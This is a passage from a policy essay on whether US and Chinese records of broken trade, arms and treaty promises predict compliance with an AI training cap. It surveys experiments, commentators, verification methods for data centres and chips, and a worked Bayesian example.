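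Schmidt found that after a state left an economic or security treaty, the other members joined fewer human rights and environmental treaties with that state. Leaving a human rights or environmental treaty had a weaker effect on joining economic and security treaties. Both effects shrank when Schmidt excluded treaties that belonged to both groups. Most of these exits were lawful, so outsiders may not have seen them as signs of unreliability. A government can also refuse to sign a treaty out of anger, without expecting the other side to cheat.

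### What survey experiments have found

In an experiment, researchers can change a state's record and hold everything else constant. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, asked Americans whether, if the United States met China's demand, China would keep a promise to stop contesting the US military presence. Takei (2024), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, asked about military build-ups by China and Japan. A survey in October 2016 was about South Korea. The last column of the table gives each result as a share of its scale's full range, so that the results are roughly comparable.

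| Experiment | Participants | What varied | Effect on belief in a new promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cebul and colleagues | Nationally representative US sample | Whether China had a good or bad record in an earlier dispute | 0.34 points higher on a five-point scale with a good record (about 9%) |
| South Korea survey | 1,098 Americans | Whether South Korea had kept or broken a treaty on prisoners of war | 23% lower after a breach, for a new treaty on protecting historical artefacts in war |
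| Takei, China | About half of 1,515 Americans | Whether participants read that a build-up departed from an earlier commitment to peace | 0.40 points lower on a four-point scale (about 13%) |
| Takei, Japan | The other half | The same | 0.16 points lower (about 5%) |

The drop was larger for China than for Japan, which fits Mercer's view that people judge rivals more harshly than allies. But the difference did not appear in other measures, such as trust in the government, and learning of the broken commitment did not clearly reduce participants' willingness to work with either country.

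The South Korea survey came closest to testing carry-over between fields. Some participants read that South Korea had broken the prisoner treaty and then judged a new treaty on prisoners, artefacts or tariffs. Expected compliance was 4.7 percentage points higher for artefacts than for prisoners, and another 10 points higher for tariffs. This seems consistent with Guzman's suggestion that a violation damages a state's reputation less in less related fields. However, nobody judged a tariff treaty after reading that South Korea had *kept* the prisoner treaty. Participants might think tariff promises are easier to keep, so the experiment cannot show how much the violation lowered expected compliance with a tariff treaty.

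A matching survey asked 1,000 South Koreans what they thought Americans would expect. The respondents predicted about the same distrust for tariffs as for artefacts, so they seem to have overestimated how far the damage to reputation would spread. A government that made the same mistake might keep a promise in order to protect a reputation that was not at risk.

In other experiments, with 4,181 people in the United States and China, participants who read that the other country had broken trade promises trusted it less. Bad past behaviour affected them more than good behaviour did. Rhetoric about military affairs and human rights also influenced their views on trade cooperation. Trade disputes between the two countries may therefore make the public in both less willing to support an AI agreement, whether or not those disputes help to predict compliance.

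### Whether past violators break their next promise

The experiments cannot show whether participants' expectations were correct, because the new promises were hypothetical. The studies of alliances and treaty exits measure how partners responded, not whether the state later broke another promise.

Within a single field, past breaches seem to predict later ones. Spain, for example, defaulted on its debts at least a dozen times between the 16th and 19th centuries. But repeated breaches may reflect a lasting problem, such as weak public finances, rather than a dishonest government.

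The evidence on whether states behave consistently across fields is mostly anecdotal. China changed its policies after nearly every trade case it lost, while Chinese firms kept supplying foreign missile programmes. The United States made its Phase One tariff cut on schedule after years of resisting some WTO rulings. These examples suggest that a state's record in one field only weakly predicts its conduct in another, but other examples could be chosen to make the link look strong.

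A better test would score many states in two unrelated fields, using the same rules, and check whether

P(breach in field B | breach in field A) > P(breach in field B | no breach in field A)

Researchers comparing records across fields would have to adjust for capacity, since a government with few officials may file both its subsidy reports and its environmental reports late. They would also have to account for how partners respond to a bad record. Governments that expect cheating may insist on inspectors or refuse to sign, leaving a habitual violator fewer chances to cheat again. A past breach could then look like a poor predictor partly because other states had guarded against another.

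## What the record implies for an AI limitation agreement

If a state's conduct in one field only weakly predicts its conduct in another, a missed soybean target is weak evidence of how that state would treat a cap on AI training. But some earlier promises resemble such a cap more closely, and writers debating an AI limitation agreement cite them. Nearly all of these writers assume that the United States and China do not trust each other. They disagree mainly over whether inspectors and penalties could make up for that.

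### Writers who expect China to cheat

McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing has a poor record on arms control and would probably not abide by limits on its AI, which nobody could currently verify. He led AI policy towards China on Joe Biden's National Security Council. He recalls that the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 talks on AI, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

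McGuire thinks that China would keep an AI agreement under some conditions. He estimates that China is eight months behind the United States in AI and expects it to refuse real limits while it believes it can catch up. If tighter export controls stretched the American lead to 18 or 24 months, he argues, China would start to want limits on American AI, and it would keep its side of the deal for fear that the United States would detect a breach and punish it.

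This prediction is only partly convincing. If China were two years behind, it would have a stronger reason to want limits on American AI, but it would also gain more by catching up in secret. Cutting off all chips would also leave Washington with less to take away later, as it found with end-use checks in Russia. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) also wants Washington to use threats, but argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

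Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, go further, writing that "Beijing intends to cheat". They argue that American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They also argue that China would gain from anything that slowed the leader, because it is behind. They compare the cheating they expect with Germany's conduct under the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's under nuclear arms control, and say that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations.

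The trade record doesn't support such a strong claim. China changed its policies after nearly every WTO case it lost, although some of the changes achieved little. American law doesn't guarantee compliance either, because Congress can override a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg infer China's intention from history and its political system, and cite no Chinese document or official as evidence of it.

They also say that AI is not a weapon that inspectors can count, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign. Yet they want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud computing, which would mean tracking much of the same hardware that inspectors would count. They acknowledge that these controls leak. They could fairly reply that keeping chips out of a country takes less knowledge than confirming what the chips already there are doing.

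A third group of opponents favours talking. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels and voluntary norms but warns against any binding limit on American developers. The institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, gives two historical warnings:

- **The Washington Naval Treaty.** Five powers limited their battleships in 1922. Japan renounced the treaty in 1934 and went on to build without limits, while the others had spent years planning their navies around the rules.
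- **The Biological Weapons Convention.** The Soviet Union signed this 1972 ban and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

Both examples are accurate, but neither closely resembles the proposed AI agreements. Japan gave the two years' notice that the naval treaty required, so the other navies had time to respond. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so it is a good argument against an unverified ban, but it is weak evidence about whether states would honour a verified one. R Street replies that AI has nothing like a ship's tonnage to measure, because a model's parameter count does not track what it can do. That is true of parameters, but most draft agreements would count chips and operations instead.

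### Plans that do not depend on trust

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, thinks that superhuman AI built with today's methods could cause human extinction. Members of its staff have written a complete draft treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, and design the rules accordingly:

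- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and training above 10²² needs approval and monitoring.
- Groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, must be in monitored facilities. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Intelligence agencies and police find existing chips, and inspectors follow new ones from the factory.
- Governments also restrict research that would make training more efficient.
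- Penalties begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and can extend to disrupting a forbidden project.

The formula for training computation given earlier implies that 16 chips, the limit, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations if each can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40% use. They would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in 18 days, so someone could still do a moderate amount of unapproved training on a legal number of chips.

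Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would require the United States to give up its lead, might expose secrets to inspectors and currently has no political support. They also distinguish covert breaches, which inspectors might find, from open ones, which only penalties can address.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, starts from the same distrust but proposes a conditional limit rather than a permanent one. The two governments would agree on warning signs, such as AI systems doing a fast-growing share of AI research, and on development steps that must stop when those signs appear. Wagman, who used to lead Israel's authority against money laundering, accepts that perfect verification is impossible. The aim is to make detection likely enough, and the consequences of cheating serious enough, that complying is the rational choice.

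Like McGuire, Wagman thinks that China would comply if it expected to lose more than it gained by breaching the agreement. But McGuire thinks that Washington must first build a larger lead, whereas Wagman would start negotiating over shared dangers. The weak point in Wagman's plan is that many of the warning signs are visible only inside companies, so governments would depend on disclosure pledges much like the WTO's rules on reporting subsidies. An unusual rise in computing power, another of the proposed signs, would be easier to check from outside.

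Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes a more modest plan called "AI safety in parallel". Each government would address the dangers for its own security, whatever the other did, and the two would exchange methods for testing models. A government's record of keeping promises hardly matters under this plan, because neither side would rely on the other's promises. But the plan sets no limits on AI, and Sheehan says that it may not be enough.

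Sheehan would also refuse to loosen chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety measures, because he thinks a half-hearted concession would not make AI safer. That is a good argument about safety research, which depends on effort, but it is weaker for a cap on training, because a government can count its chips honestly even if it does so only to get more chips.

Some researchers want the talks to prepare for stronger measures. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends using them to develop ways of verifying limits before anyone agrees to those limits. It notes that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

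### Doubts about Washington

China also has reasons to doubt that the United States would keep an AI agreement. CGTN (2025), China's international state broadcaster, called the United States "unpredictable and unreliable, even to its allies", citing its withdrawals from the Paris climate agreement and UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, sees a contradiction in Washington wanting to discuss shared dangers from AI while expanding sanctions and export controls against Chinese developers. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards. Xiao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also criticises the Chinese government for not publishing clear aims for the talks.

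Critics outside China have made similar complaints. The Libertarian Institute's *Sergei Lavrov is Right* discusses a Russian charge that the United States cannot keep agreements, and traces the pattern back to the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The American political scientist Ian Bremmer said in a commentary for GZERO Media (2025) that foreign leaders were coming to see the United States as less reliable. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the Trump administration has lost the trust of European allies, making it harder for them to act together towards China.

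Most of these are opinions, and several come from governments or groups with a reason to criticise American policy. One that looks better in hindsight is Modern Diplomacy's *China is holding up its end of the bargain* (3 September 2025), which asked whether the United States would honour the trade understanding it had reached with China in Geneva that year. Less than four weeks later, Washington issued the affiliates rule, and the trade war resumed.

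American conduct is better evidence than any of this commentary. The United States has ignored WTO rulings more often than other members and raised its tariffs far above the limits it had accepted. The closest precedent for an AI agreement is the 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States left after Iran had limited its nuclear programme and admitted inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. China would face a similar risk if it capped its developers' AI training in return for American chips, because a new American president could stop the exports.

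Washington's broken commitments are therefore at least as well documented as Beijing's, but the likely failures under an AI agreement differ. The main danger is that the United States openly reverses its commitment, or that Chinese companies evade a limit while their government denies it or fails to stop them. Inspectors can help detect evasion. A reversal does less damage if each side delivers its part in stages, so that neither gives up much before the other has acted.

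Chinese leaders have often called for international rules on AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many such statements, including Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 for laws and monitoring to keep AI under human control. These statements are some evidence that Beijing takes the danger seriously, but little evidence that it would comply with an agreement, because a government that planned to cheat would make the same statements, which is what Dodge and Hochberg expect.

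### How an AI cap differs from earlier promises

The pledges examined so far vary in what a state could gain by cheating and how soon its partner would notice.

| Feature | Purchase pledges | Rare-earth supply | Audit and end-use inspections | China's missile pledges | Cap on AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of cheating to the state | Low | Moderate, as bargaining power | Moderate, as secrecy | Low by 2000, though firms profited | Possibly very high |
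| Secrecy | Customs records show the result | Slow licensing can hide intent | A refusal is visible | Often possible | Possible, especially at small sites |
| Speed of detection | Weeks or months | Months | Days or weeks | Months or years | Days at a monitored site, perhaps never at a hidden one |
| Can the state undo a breach? | Yes, by buying later | Mostly, by shipping later | Yes, by admitting inspectors | No, once the buyer has the parts | No, once someone has trained and copied the model |
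| State's control of its firms | Strong only over state buyers | Strong | Strong | Weak over small traders | Potentially strong over a few large developers |
| Can the partner retaliate in kind? | Yes, by buying less or raising tariffs | Yes, by withholding other goods | Yes, by closing its markets to the firms | Hardly | Yes, by training again, but perhaps too late |

China's missile pledges are the closest match for the cap, because both are promises of restraint that a government must enforce on companies, and a breach of either can be secret and permanent. The audit and end-use inspections are the closest match for the duty to admit inspectors. Purchase commitments are the least similar to an AI limitation agreement.

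The missile case differs from the AI case in who benefits. The Chinese state gained little from the later sales of missile parts, and the weapons went to other countries. A state that secretly trained a more capable AI model would keep the advantage for itself. Relying on the poor record of Chinese missile-part exporters could therefore lead us to overestimate how hard it would be to police companies under an AI agreement and underestimate the government's own temptation to cheat.

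The audit inspections differ from those an AI agreement would need because American inspectors never had to search for a secret audit. A company that sells shares in New York is public, and so is the name of its auditor, so the inspectors always knew which firms to examine. China also always hosted the inspections, whereas an AI agreement would require the United States to open its own data centres to Chinese or international staff.

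Enforcement could be easier for AI because there are so few developers. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay that was a runner-up for a prize, contrasts about two dozen organisations at the frontier of AI with the 50,000 exporters that found ways around American trade restrictions. It argues that governments can still reach these developers directly, but not for long, because capable models that anyone can download are spreading. The essay probably overstates how closely American developers are tied to the state, and it mentions a dispute between one of them, Anthropic, and the Pentagon. A government with enough control over its developers to enforce a cap can also help them break it in secret.

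How much a state expects to gain by cheating depends on what its leaders believe about AI. If they think a more capable model would give them a lasting military advantage, the expected gain could be larger than any trade penalty. If they think nobody could control the model, they would expect to gain nothing by building it first. Wagman notes that neither government benefits from losing control of its systems, and a government convinced of this would have a reason to comply even without a penalty. No trade promise gives governments this kind of reason, so past trade conduct cannot show how strong it would be.

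Retaliation works well for tariffs because the injured country can match the harm. In AI, the injured country could resume training, but the cheater would have a head start. Estimates of how far China trails the United States range from about six months (Scher and colleagues' draft) to eight (McGuire). If American developers had stopped, a Chinese breach that stayed secret for that long could erase the lead. Catching up would probably take longer, since a hidden project would have far less computing power than China's whole industry. If the United States cheated, the gap would widen and China would have even more trouble matching the harm.

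### What inspectors could find

Verification studies distinguish between confirming what known data centres are doing and finding unknown ones. Researchers are much more confident about the first.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even at short notice, if they had the political will and the monitored countries cooperated. Most of the technical methods would need years of development. Until then, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed.

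One of the more promising methods would limit the connections between chips. Thousands of chips must exchange huge amounts of data to train a large model, but answering users' questions requires much less data exchange. Inspectors could, for example, allow fast links within groups of 128 chips but only slow links between groups. The data centre could then keep serving customers but would be very inefficient for a large training run.

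Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six sources of evidence that could back each other up:

| Source of evidence | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep a record of what they ran | Nobody has yet made them secure enough against a determined state |
| Devices on network cables | They copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job | Still needs development |
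| Power meters and other sensors | They show whether the declared jobs account for all the computing | Still needs development |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Spies and intercepted messages reveal hidden projects | Outsiders cannot easily check the evidence |

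The three that rely on people could start soonest, but it is unclear how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the other three until engineers make substantial progress.

Finding hidden sites may be harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that most pay more attention to monitoring declared sites than to finding undeclared ones. It estimates that outsiders can find most sites that hold 10,000 H100-class chips, because such sites draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of that size. In one test, software examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones in the sample. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

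Whether this is good enough depends on the cap. The four proposals that specify a cap set it between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. The table combines the detection estimates with the training times from the earlier formula.

| Chips at a hidden site | Power | Likelihood that outsiders find it | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | High, but hiding it may be possible | 290 days | 7 hours |
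| 10,000 | 10 MW | High unless someone disguises it | 8 years | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Low | 79 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Very low | 790 years | 290 days |

With a cap of 10²⁷, inspectors could ignore small sites, because only a very large one could exceed the cap within a year. A hidden container of chips could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ in ten months. These times are only a rough guide for single sites, and developers could also link several small sites together.

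The higher cap might not stay adequate for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a cap of 10²⁷ would have to fall to 10²⁴ in a little over six years to block the same models. Their draft therefore restricts research as well as computing, although limits on research would be harder to verify than the number of chips.

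The other difficulty is chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips to an owner. They expect that many of the rest are traceable too, but that about a million might not be. Smuggled chips would be among the hardest to locate. A million H100-class chips working together could perform 10²⁷ operations in about a month, but they would be extremely difficult to hide in one place because they would use as much electricity as a large city.

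R Street is therefore wrong that a compliant AI programme would necessarily look the same as a forbidden one, at least under a high cap on computation. McGuire has better reason to doubt that anyone could verify an agreement today. Koopmanschap and Barten say that only one analysis supports their 10-megawatt figure, that the effects of deliberate concealment are very uncertain, and that intelligence agencies may be able to see more than public researchers can. They also do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which would be the main question in a treaty between the two.

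### If nobody could enforce the agreement

Detection deters cheating only if the cheater then faces consequences. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a pact between China and the NATO countries in which no member could stop another's AI development. Under such a pact, the great powers would face only minor material penalties for a breach, and their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations.

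Concern for reputation is likely to restrain states least in this situation. A secret breach does not damage a state's reputation until someone discovers it. Even then, trading partners might carry on much as before if states have separate reputations in different fields. Finke adds that reputation is especially valuable if countries with advanced AI continue to gain from trading with countries that lack it, which is uncertain. A government that expected AI to make it far less dependent on other countries would have less reason to care about its reputation with them.

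Some designs would make the penalty nearly automatic. In one, the members would hold digital keys to each other's AI chips, and any of them could stop the others' development by withholding its key. Governments might be reluctant to accept this, since a rival could also withhold its key to put pressure on them in an unrelated dispute. The necessary hardware also does not exist yet.

An agreement also has to deal with lawful withdrawal. Finke recommends four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading AI data centre. That is shorter than the notice required by most of the 86 international agreements in one study. Longer notice would give the other members more warning, but might discourage governments from joining.

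Four months may not be enough if the leaving state already has the chips. The MIRI draft lets monitored data centres go on running existing models. A country with a million H100-class chips could switch them to training on the day it left and pass 10²⁷ operations a month later. Scher and colleagues say that destroying the chips would delay this by years, but they kept the chips in the plan so that people could continue using today's AI.

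### How much one breach should change an estimate

Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50% chance that another state is reliable, meaning that it would keep an AI agreement. The official then learns that it broke an earlier promise. The official should ask how likely this breach would have been if the state were reliable, and how likely if it were not:

P(reliable after breach) = 0.5 × a / (0.5 × a + 0.5 × b)

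Here a is the probability that a reliable state would commit the breach, and b is the probability that an unreliable one would. The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works and are not estimates for China or the United States.

| Breach | a | b | Chance that the state is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a purchase target | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 43% |
| Refused an inspection | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 / 0.30 ≈ 17% |

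Both breaches lower the estimate, but the refused inspection lowers it far more. Even a reliable state will often miss an ambitious purchase target, because private companies won't buy or a pandemic disrupts trade. Admitting an inspector is usually within a government's power, so a refusal is better evidence about its intentions. The ratio of a to b matters more than the size of the breach, so a $200 billion shortfall can be weaker evidence than one refused inspection.

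The result depends on the inputs. If the official thought that even reliable states often refuse inspections to protect military secrets, a might be 0.3, and a refusal would lower the estimate only to about 38%. The official also shouldn't count several breaches with the same cause separately. If a state missed its targets for cars, aircraft and services because of the same pandemic, those three misses are much weaker evidence than three independent breaches.

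The calculation so far treats reliability as a single trait. Suppose instead there is only a 30% chance that the state's reliability on earlier promises carries over to AI, and that otherwise the earlier record is irrelevant and the estimate stays at 50%:

Missed purchase target: 0.3 × 43% + 0.7 × 50% ≈ 48%

Refused inspection: 0.3 × 17% + 0.7 × 50% ≈ 40%

The purchase target now hardly matters. The official might reasonably give the refused inspection a higher carry-over figure, because an AI agreement would also depend on inspectors.

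The quality of verification can matter more than even a large difference in these estimates. Suppose an unreliable state always cheats and a reliable one never does. If a state has a 17% chance of being reliable and inspectors catch 90% of cheating, the chance of an undetected breach is 83% × 10%, or about 8%. If the state has a 43% chance of being reliable but inspectors catch 20% of cheating, the chance of an undetected breach is 57% × 80%, or about 46%. Good inspectors would probably also deter some states that would otherwise cheat, which would widen the gap.
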